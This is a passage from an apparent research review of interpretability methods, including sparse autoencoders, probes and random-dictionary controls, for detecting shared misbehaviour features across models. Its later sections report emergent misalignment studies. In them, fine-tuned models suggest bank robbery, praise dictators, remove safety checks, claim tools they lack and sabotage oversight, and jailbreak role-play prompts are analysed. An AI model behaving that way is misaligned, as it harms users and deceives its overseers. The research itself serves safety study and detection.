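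Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up this possibility and closed much of the performance gap. They replaced the published descriptions of latents with labels from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They then dropped latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and tuned the steering strength for each. On Gemma 2 9B, these latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has a natural advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

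This result shows that SAEs contain better steering latents than AxBench suggested. It is weaker evidence that an SAE has a good latent for a concept chosen in advance, because the procedure keeps the best-matching pairs and drops the rest. Someone with a model organism of flattery needs a latent for flattery, which the procedure may have dropped. The procedure also uses labelled data to choose the latents, which removes one of the main advantages of SAEs over probes.

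### Known and unknown concepts

A common reply is that these tests measure the wrong thing. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) distinguishes tasks in which someone supplies a concept from tasks in which the concept is the answer. Probing and steering are the first kind, since the researcher starts with a concept such as "harmful intent" or "baseball" and looks for a direction. An auditor who asks what is biasing a model's decisions has no concept to supply and no labels to train a probe with. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts, but argue that they remain powerful tools for finding unknown ones, such as unexpected predictors of health outcomes and accidental patterns in existing medical models.

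The probing studies partly support this. The question-mark latent was a discovery of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in two public datasets. In one, a mix of human and AI-written text, the AI text was more likely to end with a full stop. In the other, some sentences were wrongly labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The predictions of a single latent repeatedly differed from these labels and were often correct. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the latent was much more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

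However, the researchers found that logistic regression could reveal the same problems. The sentences on which the probe most confidently contradicted the grammar labels were also mostly ungrammatical, and when they ran the human-or-AI probe on millions of tokens of other text, it responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still think that SAEs made the work considerably easier, because public tools already describe the latents. They also expect the probe to miss a dataset's second or third most important pattern, since it gives one direction, while an SAE lists several latents separately. SAEs therefore need to be compared with simple methods for discovery too, as Kempf and colleagues did for differences between two models' answers.

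Interpretability researcher Sam Marks raised another objection to the probing tests in a discussion of the DeepMind results, arguing that even a perfect SAE, with every concept in its own latent and nothing missing, might not give probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiments test a claim about classifiers, that they work better when they use only a few sensible concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs. A reader of the post by Kantamneni and Engels suggested that a perfect SAE could do worse than ordinary probes because a task may depend on too many basic concepts for 16 latents to capture, or because the model may not represent the answer as a direction at layer 20. Someone who replied agreed that using the same layer for every task favoured ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made much difference.

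Nanda replied to Marks that he would have accepted an SAE probe that came close to the linear probe. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE was poor. This seems fair for harmful intent, a concept safety researchers would want an SAE to find, but the gap doesn't show which explanation is true.

Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that a model may have its own notion of harm, "schmarmful", which may agree with human labels 98% of the time. A probe trained on human labels is fitted to the human notion, while an SAE trained on the model's activations might find the model's own notion and would then score worse than the probe on the benchmark. The commenter proposed predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human label.

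### What a dictionary-based match has to beat

When researchers already know which misbehaviour they are looking for, a probe is the baseline for any claim that two models share it. Suppose a model organism and a deployed model started from the same base model, and a crosscoder finds a shared latent for flattery. A researcher can train a linear probe, or compute a difference in means, on the organism's flattering and honest answers, then apply that direction unchanged to the deployed model. If the probe separates the deployed model's flattering answers from its honest ones with an AUC of 0.95 and the latent reaches only 0.75, the latent captures at most part of what the two models have in common. The researcher should also subtract each direction from the deployed model's activations and compare how much the flattery falls. If the models started from different base models, the researcher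 must first translate the probe's direction into the deployed model's activation space, as with a decoder vector.

A latent that does worse than the probe in this comparison could still be closer to the model's own concept. To show that, the researcher would need evidence from the model's behaviour, such as the latent predicting the deployed model's answers to new prompts when the probe does not. Without such evidence, the researcher can't assume the probe is closer either, because a direction that detects flattery may play no part in producing it.

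A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can't train one to detect a misbehaviour that nobody has identified. For example, a deployed model's odd answers might have a cause its developers haven't thought of. Results on known concepts don't settle whether a sparse autoencoder helps in such cases. Once a latent suggests what the misbehaviour is, researchers can collect examples, and a probe becomes the baseline again.

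Marks describes a harder case, in which people can name the concept but can't easily collect examples that isolate it. A model may give an answer because it believes the answer or because it thinks the user does. The user and the model usually agree, so a probe trained on most data could learn either reason. Marks thinks interpretability could help here, because a person can read the descriptions of the latents and remove the ones that concern the wrong reason. He and colleagues had done something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender latents without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than it had looked. Another participant doubted that the problem would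 arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

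## Random dictionaries that score nearly as well as trained ones

A dictionary that has learned little or nothing is an even simpler baseline than a linear probe. Researchers usually trust a latent because it has a readable description, or because its SAE reconstructs activations well or has good benchmark scores. If a largely random dictionary does about as well, these are weak reasons to think that a latent captures a feature of the model, and even weaker reasons to think that two matched latents capture the same feature in two models.

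### Good reconstruction without the right features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations. They created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, the ideal settings for these data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

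When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. Yet these three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered a reasonable reconstruction.

In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7–9%, and almost all of those were the most common features.

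This is possible because some features are much more common than others. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, so an SAE can lower its average error a lot with those alone. The most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK recovered exactly that 43%, it would miss every feature that appears in fewer than about one activation in 1,100, and a feature for deceiving the user could easily be rarer than that in ordinary text.

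The test packs 32 features into each dimension, which makes it harder than earlier toy experiments, which typically used about two. But its features are independent of one another, while those of real models are correlated, and this makes the test easier. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. They suspect that TopK's advantage is an artifact of simple data, because on real activations TopK SAEs did no better against random baselines than the other designs. That is weak evidence, since they also argue that the scores used on real activations cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one.

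### Dictionaries with one half frozen

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE that keep part of the network at or near its random starting values:

- The Frozen Decoder never changes its decoder vectors and learns only when each latent should fire.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust each decoder vector, but the vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
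- The Frozen Encoder never changes its encoder vectors, which largely determine the texts that activate each latent. It learns the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of training text. The main scores were close. On automatic interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict from a latent's description whether a text activates that latent, the frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent classifies texts by properties such as topic or language, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. An editing test might swap latent strengths so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

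No single frozen SAE achieved all of these scores. The table gives the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
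| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Across all three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better than a frozen one in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Trained dictionaries usually score higher, but the margins seem small given that the frozen ones are partly random.

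The editing score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. At the other two layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 and 0.53. They could barely edit anything, so a tie with them doesn't show that a frozen SAE can edit facts.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can turn partway towards a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions, so no latent can point straight at it. But in 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction $\mathbf{s}$ is almost perpendicular to a feature $\mathbf{f}$, and the 0.8 limit allows the vector $0.8\,\mathbf{s}+0.6\,\mathbf{f}$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The encoder is also free to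 learn exactly when the feature is present. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with the feature, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score to 0.64. The freedom to turn towards features therefore explains some of the performance, but probably not most of it.

### Readable labels for a network that has learned nothing

Another way to remove learning is to randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread as the originals. In another they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the other weights, and in a third they used the model as it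 was before training.

Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents per SAE, then use each description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, descriptions for the randomised versions scored about as well as those for the trained model. On the smallest, the trained model had a clearer lead, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

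The control suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can dedicate a latent to it, and a latent that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the randomised models, latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. They recommend measuring abstractness directly because the usual scores don't capture it.

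How well random networks do depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest language is unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

This matters when matching latents by activation correlation. Two models with the same tokenizer would probably both have a "Tuesday" latent, and they would fire on the same tokens even if one model had random weights. Such a match reflects the text. A match between two flattery latents is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if both fire on many differently worded compliments than if both fire mainly on the word "great".

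### Scores that ignore the decoder

Chanin measured the noise in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs, by running six of its tests five times each on one unchanged Gemma Scope SAE. For probing with one latent, two single-run scores have to differ by about 0.035 before one can conclude that the SAEs differ, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. The larger suite of 113 probing tasks, sae-probes, needs a difference of only about 0.004, so it would be a better test of whether frozen dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones.

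Two benchmarks can give better SAEs lower scores. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe that has learned a false cue (for example, that all doctors are men), removes the latents most associated with the cue and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that matter most for one category and checks whether probes for related categories still work. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal at the benchmark's standard setting. Chanin recommends dropping both benchmarks.

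Probing scores tracked the true quality of SAEs on the artificial data. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, while their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A mediocre dictionary can therefore still get a very high probing score.

The experiment most relevant to matching two models uses a shuffled decoder. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and randomly reassigned its decoder vectors among the latents, so a latent that fires on French text might now add the direction for baseball. He also built an SAE with random encoder and decoder vectors and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original.

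| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

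Shuffling had no measurable effect on the first three scores, because they depend only on when and how strongly latents fire, not on the decoder vectors. But researchers usually match latents between two models by comparing decoder vectors, and they also use these vectors for steering. An SAE could have excellent probing and interpretability scores and still have decoder vectors that are useless for matching.

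Ordinary training prevents errors as extreme as a shuffled decoder, since the wrong vectors would ruin the reconstruction, but milder errors are realistic. A dictionary that is too small, or has too low an L0, mixes parts of other features into a latent's decoder vector. If the latent still fires on the right texts, its label and probing scores would not show the error.

The fully random SAE scored far below the original on every benchmark. This seems to contradict the claim that random dictionaries nearly match trained ones, mostly because the two groups randomised different amounts of the SAE. The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are only half random, and training adapts the free half to the frozen one. An encoder can learn which of 73,728 random directions to combine, and a decoder can learn what to add when a random latent fires. This is enough for editing scores of 0.55 to 0.73,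 compared with 0.29 when nothing is trained.

The two studies agree fairly well on probing with five latents. The fully random SAE scored 0.11 lower than the original, and the frozen ones scored 0.05 to 0.13 lower. Interpretability depends mostly on the encoder. The Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose encoder is trained, came within 0.02 of the trained SAE, while only about 30% of the latents in the Frozen Encoder scored above 0.7. The frozen baselines show that an SAE can score nearly as well as a trained one without learning the directions that a matching method would compare, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

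### One direction that dominates the activations

Variance explained can also mislead because of massive activations, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). These are enormous values that many language models produce in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens, often the first in a text. Models use them to manage attention, and they are largely unrelated to the text's content. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component.

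If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{main}}$ is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is about $U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the main direction, so an SAE that left a third of that portion unexplained still explained 99.96% of the total.

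The main direction $\mathbf{v}$ also disrupts matching. One latent pointing along $\mathbf{v}$ could rebuild an activation of $100\,\mathbf{v}$, but so could two latents with the directions $0.3\,\mathbf{v}+0.954\,\mathbf{u}$ and $0.3\,\mathbf{v}-0.954\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. If both fire with strength 167, the sideways parts cancel and the sum is about $100\,\mathbf{v}$. TopK doesn't favor one latent over two if both fit within its limit on active latents. Another seed may produce a pair with a different sideways direction $\mathbf{u}'$, and if $\mathbf{u}'$ is roughly at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$, the new latents would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the first pair.

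Removing one latent of the pair leaves about 159 units of $\mathbf{u}$ uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes these latents look very important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much damage removing each one caused. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. Removing only the part of a top latent that lay outside the main direction still caused 88–100% of the damage in the four models they tested, as the cancellation account predicts.

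Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents matter more to the model than unstable ones. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's results, because they also found a weak tendency across whole dictionaries for important latents to return more often. That tendency reverses among the most important latents, which are where a researcher looking for the mechanism behind a misbehaviour would start.

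Their remedy is to subtract the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that return with a new seed from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving latents that partly align with the main direction out of the ranking works about as well. On a grammar task, swapping the strengths of a few latents from the corrected ranking succeeded on 9% of sentences in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with none for the original ranking. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK also works, because two tilted latents need a total strength of 333 where one aligned latent needs 100. But an L1 penalty on the summed decoder lengths produces false chat-only latents in crosscoders, so adding one there could solve one problem and cause another.

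The correction hardly changes the share of all latents that reappear with a new seed, which is between 44% and 68% after it. It also makes little difference for Gemma 2 2B, where 87% of the top latents already reappeared without it. Since most of the experiments on frozen and shuffled SAEs used that model, massive activations probably don't explain their results.

Delisle and Tan also trained TopK crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, such as a checkpoint from about halfway through training and the final model. With three seeds and 8,192 latents, 60–73% of all latents had a match in another run, one of the few such measurements for crosscoders on a real model. Only 3–4% of the 50 latents that contributed most to the reconstruction had a match, but removing the main direction raised this to 83–93%. The same happened when both inputs were identical, so an auditor comparing two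 identical models could find a latent that looks important and then fail to find it again after retraining the crosscoder.

Dominant latents can also make average scores misleading. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's share of the total latent activity on an input. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of that activity, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. The latents that contributed most were also less interpretable and more often near-duplicates of others. Most interpretability scores weight all latents equally, so a dictionary can have a high average even when its most active latents are its least reliable.

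### Testing a match against random dictionaries

If a researcher matches a flattery latent in a model organism with one in a deployed model, the readable label on each latent is modest evidence that it captures a real feature. About 30% of latents with random encoder vectors had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Even if every latent that captures a real feature scored that well, a score above 0.7 would multiply the odds that a latent is real rather than random by only about 3.3 ($1/0.3$).

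Labels are more useful in combination with a decoder match because the two come from different parts of the SAE. The label depends on when a latent fires, while the match depends on the direction it adds. If a researcher pairs two latents by comparing their decoder vectors and only then finds that both respond to flattery, a shuffled decoder would produce that agreement only by luck.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well overall without learning a rare feature. A more relevant check is the reconstruction error on the flattering answers, with the main direction left out. A good benchmark score also doesn't show that any particular latent is reliable, though a poor one is a reason to distrust the dictionary. Among the benchmarks that Chanin still considers usable, only the causal editing score fell when he shuffled the decoder.

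Sharing a random seed probably inflated the matches between layers in Gemma Scope, and it affects frozen decoders most. Two Frozen Decoder SAEs with the same seed have identical decoder vectors, so every latent would match perfectly between any two models whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Trained SAEs can keep some of this resemblance. Korznikov and colleagues tracked one during training and found that most of its decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions after 5% of the steps, when it already explained 80% of the variance (it ended at 86%). If two latents each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same starting direction but have moved away from it in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is 0.81, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.7 for a match.

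The test is demanding when the seeds differ. If two Soft-Frozen latents with unrelated starting directions both move as far as they can towards the same feature, their cosine is only $0.6\times0.6 = 0.36$. Latents that recur across independent seeds have therefore moved much further than a Soft-Frozen SAE allows. Reproducibility also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, as the control by Gerasimov and colleagues showed, but readable labels often do not.

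The researcher can also run the matching procedure on dictionaries that should not produce a match. One control pairs the organism's SAE with a frozen SAE of the deployed model, and another pairs it with an SAE of a randomised copy of that model. Finding a "flattery" counterpart in the real model is weak evidence if the procedure also finds one in 8 of 20 such controls, and much stronger evidence if it finds none. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, so these controls are practical for small models. They have not tried frozen baselines on crosscoders, so nobody yet knows how many shared latents a half-random crosscoder would have.

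## The toxic persona latent and emergent misalignment

The best-known claim that several misaligned models share a feature concerns one latent in OpenAI's GPT-4o. This latent becomes more active in many versions of the model that researchers fine-tuned to give bad answers on different subjects.

These versions show emergent misalignment, in which misbehaviour spreads from one narrow subject to unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Most of this broad misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain the effect.

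Wang and colleagues got similar results by training on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Rewarding OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in several subjects also caused broad misbehaviour. This reinforcement learning gave the model only a score for each answer, with no misaligned text to copy. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that training draws on a representation the model already has. If so, model organisms made with very different data could share that representation.

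### How the researchers found latent #10

Wang and colleagues used the same SAE, trained on the base model, to analyze every version of GPT-4o. It has 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token, and is applied to the middle layer. They ranked the latents by their average rise in activation on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, across nine organisms, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Latents are numbered by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

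The researchers then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, tuned the steering strength for the 40 with the strongest effects, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. Latent #10 was the most effective. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned model organisms made them less misaligned.

In ordinary text, the latent fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues therefore call it the "toxic persona" latent. It separated the jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96.

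They propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so strengthening the villain character helps the model fit the bad examples but also brings out the villain's other habits. To test this, they added the latent to the original model, without fine-tuning, and measured how well it predicted each training set. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. This is good evidence that strengthening the latent is an easy way to fit the bad data.

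### Where the latent rises and where it stays quiet

The change in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects tested. Part of this separation is expected, because the researchers chose the latent from those whose activation rose most in nine of the misaligned models. But they did not use the models trained on correct answers to rank the latents, so it is informative that latent #10's activation did not rise in those models.

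| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | Score on the misalignment test | Latent #10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice or insecure code | Misaligned | Rises strongly |
| Correct advice or secure code | Not misaligned | Little or no rise |
| 5% wrong and 95% correct answers | 0% | Rises |
| Code that cheats on its tests | 0% | Rises, but less than with wrong advice |
| Human-written answers, good or bad | Under 1% for models that stay coherent | Barely active |

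The latent was proposed as an early warning because its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, or about 300 of the 6,000 in each training set. Misalignment became visible only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, the model's tendency to write insecure code also rose before its broad misbehaviour did, so the latent may have been tracking that narrow habit at that stage.

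The model that learned to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the misalignment test, but it claimed to have used tools it didn't have and removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The rise in latent #10 was therefore a valid warning, but it didn't identify the cause of every problem. Steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 increased sabotage of oversight but not false claims about tools. Steering it with a different latent, for characters who lie, did increase those claims. Two models can therefore share an active latent even though some of their misbehaviour has other causes.

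The human-written data matter most for comparing model organisms with models that become misaligned on their own, because they are closer to what a developer might use by accident. Training on them made some models both incoherent and misaligned without activating latent #10. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect, since good human data caused nearly as much of this misalignment as bad data.

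Even among models trained on synthetic data, the mechanisms match only partially. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activate latents for sarcasm, and those trained on subtly wrong advice activate one for understatement. The models also misbehave in different ways, and no single latent reproduces any model's full pattern of misbehavior. The toxic persona latent may be the largest part shared by several slightly different mechanisms.

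### One SAE for every model

Using one SAE avoids both the same-model ceiling and the crosscoder artifacts, but it leaves open whether another SAE would contain the latent. Wang and colleagues' SAE has 2.1 million latents, more than any dictionary in the seed experiments, where overlap usually fell as dictionaries grew. If another SAE lacked the latent, the steering results would still hold, because they concern a direction in GPT-4o, but it would be less clear that "toxic persona" is one unit. Four of the ten latents concern sarcasm and have fairly similar decoder vectors, so a smaller dictionary might merge them, and a larger one might split latent #10 into separate latents for different kinds of villain.

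Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, trained SAEs for smaller open models and reported features similar to the toxic persona latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* found latents that steer misalignment in all six of its model organisms of emergent misalignment. These results make it likely that most dictionaries will contain some such latent, but not that it will be the same one.

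The SAE might also fit a model less well after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues expected their brief fine-tuning to leave most representations unchanged, and they suggest that longer training might require a crosscoder. The steering results make it less likely that the misbehaviour depended mainly on a new concept that the SAE lacks, because subtracting an existing direction would then probably not have reduced it much.

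A simple direction might do as well as the latent. Wang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a model's mean activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Wang and colleagues judge that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did, but they did not measure the difference. Soligo and colleagues' vector is therefore the baseline for judging latent #10.

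### A penalty that carries over between organisms

If several organisms share a mechanism, a treatment developed on one should work on the others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the original model with an organism trained on bad financial advice and selected 20 latents that could both cause and reduce misalignment when used for steering. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on changes in those latents. For latents that rise with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

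$$\lambda\sum_{k}\max\!\big(0,\ f_k^{\,\text{tuned}}-f_k^{\,\text{original}}\big)^2$$

If a latent has strength 2 in the original model and 5 in the new one, it adds $9\lambda$ to the loss. If it falls to 1, it adds nothing. For latents that normally fall with misalignment, the loss penalizes decreases instead.

The 20 latents were found using bad financial advice, but the penalty also worked for other bad training data, such as health advice and vulnerable code. Averaged over six subjects, it cut emergent misalignment by 93%. The models still gave the bad advice they were trained to give, with about a 4% relative drop, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random latents, or picking the latents that rose most without checking their effect by steering, reduced emergent misalignment much less.

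This is strong evidence that these organisms share something, because the treatment was developed on one and worked on the rest. But they all started from the same model, and most learned from similar synthetic bad advice, so the result doesn't show that the treatment would work on a model that became misaligned in another way. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also got good results with a smaller Llama model and with Qwen 2.5 7B, but they used a separate SAE for each and searched for the latents again, so their results show that the procedure transfers between models, not that the latents correspond.

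BLOCK-EM outperformed steering during or after training, but this doesn't settle whether SAE latents are better than simple directions, because the methods also differed in how they intervened. A fairer test would apply BLOCK-EM's penalty along a difference-in-means direction.

When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu doubt that the latents had changed their meaning. Misalignment also returned when they froze every layer after the one with the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at that layer with the original model's, so the cause was at that layer or earlier. They then searched for latents again and found new ones that could steer misalignment. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

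The same Llama model can therefore become misaligned in similar ways through different latents. The penalty forced this change, so it may be rare in ordinary training. But if a deployed model doesn't use a model organism's latents, researchers can't conclude that the two misbehave for unrelated reasons, since different latents may cover different parts of the same representation.

### Four open models matched by category

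Emergent misalignment also occurs in models from different companies. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using public SAEs with 131,000 or 262,000 latents. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They also fine-tuned a comparison model on good advice about the same subject, to exclude changes that come only from the subject.

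Between 7% and 27% of each dictionary's latents changed in average activation, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Vetter and colleagues took the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most for each subject, and sorted them by hand using their text explanations. Most had no obvious connection to alignment. But in all four models, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and latents for refusal, safety, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

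Matching by category avoids pairing latents one by one, and it tolerates differences in dictionary size, because a general sarcasm latent and five narrow ones fall into the same category. But it supports a much weaker claim. If a reader would file one latent in a hundred under sarcasm based on its explanation, a random set of 200 would include at least one with a probability of 87% ($1-0.99^{200}$), and random sets from all four models would each include one 56% of the time. Even dictionaries with random parts can have latents with plausible labels. A useful control would count the latents in each category in random sets of 200, or among latents that become more active after harmless training.

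Steering provides a better test. Vetter and colleagues tried about 30 candidates per model and counted the highest rate of misaligned answers at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent:

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
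| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

They also steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, drawn from the same high-ranking groups. Steering with these produced an average of 0.2% misaligned answers or less, compared with 2–5% for the chosen candidates. So the explanations helped identify latents that matter, although only a fifth of the candidates worked. How far a latent had shifted didn't predict its steering effect.

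The strongest latents differ considerably between models, and only Gemma 3's closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. Three of the four effective Llama latents, and one of Qwen's, also appear in Arditi and Chen's results, but Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for those models. The overlap shows that two selection procedures found some of the same latents in a single dictionary for each model, but not what a dictionary trained with another seed would contain.

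The study also shows why a latent that can cause or suppress a behaviour may not be the one responsible for it. The strongest Qwen and Gemma 2 latents could make an aligned model misbehave, but subtracting them did not reliably realign the organisms. Strengthening a Llama latent for statements about being an assistant cut one organism's misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. That latent's activation had fallen during training, so restoring it may have reversed part of the cause, but a general push towards good behaviour could have the same effect. Steering in both directions is better evidence than steering in one, but it still doesn't identify the mechanism the organism uses.

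In another experiment, Vetter and colleagues collected web documents, often about villains or domination, that strongly activated some of these latents. Training on the documents didn't produce coherent misalignment, which fits Wang and colleagues' results with human-written data. GPT-4o-mini then used the documents to write new question-answer pairs, and training on these did produce it. Pairs based on a Gemma 3 latent made Gemma 2 misaligned on up to 11% of answers. This suggests that the two latents respond to text that affects both models, although villainous material written by another model might misalign almost any chat model. Pairs based on random documents had an effect too, but a smaller one.

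### A persona subspace found without a dictionary

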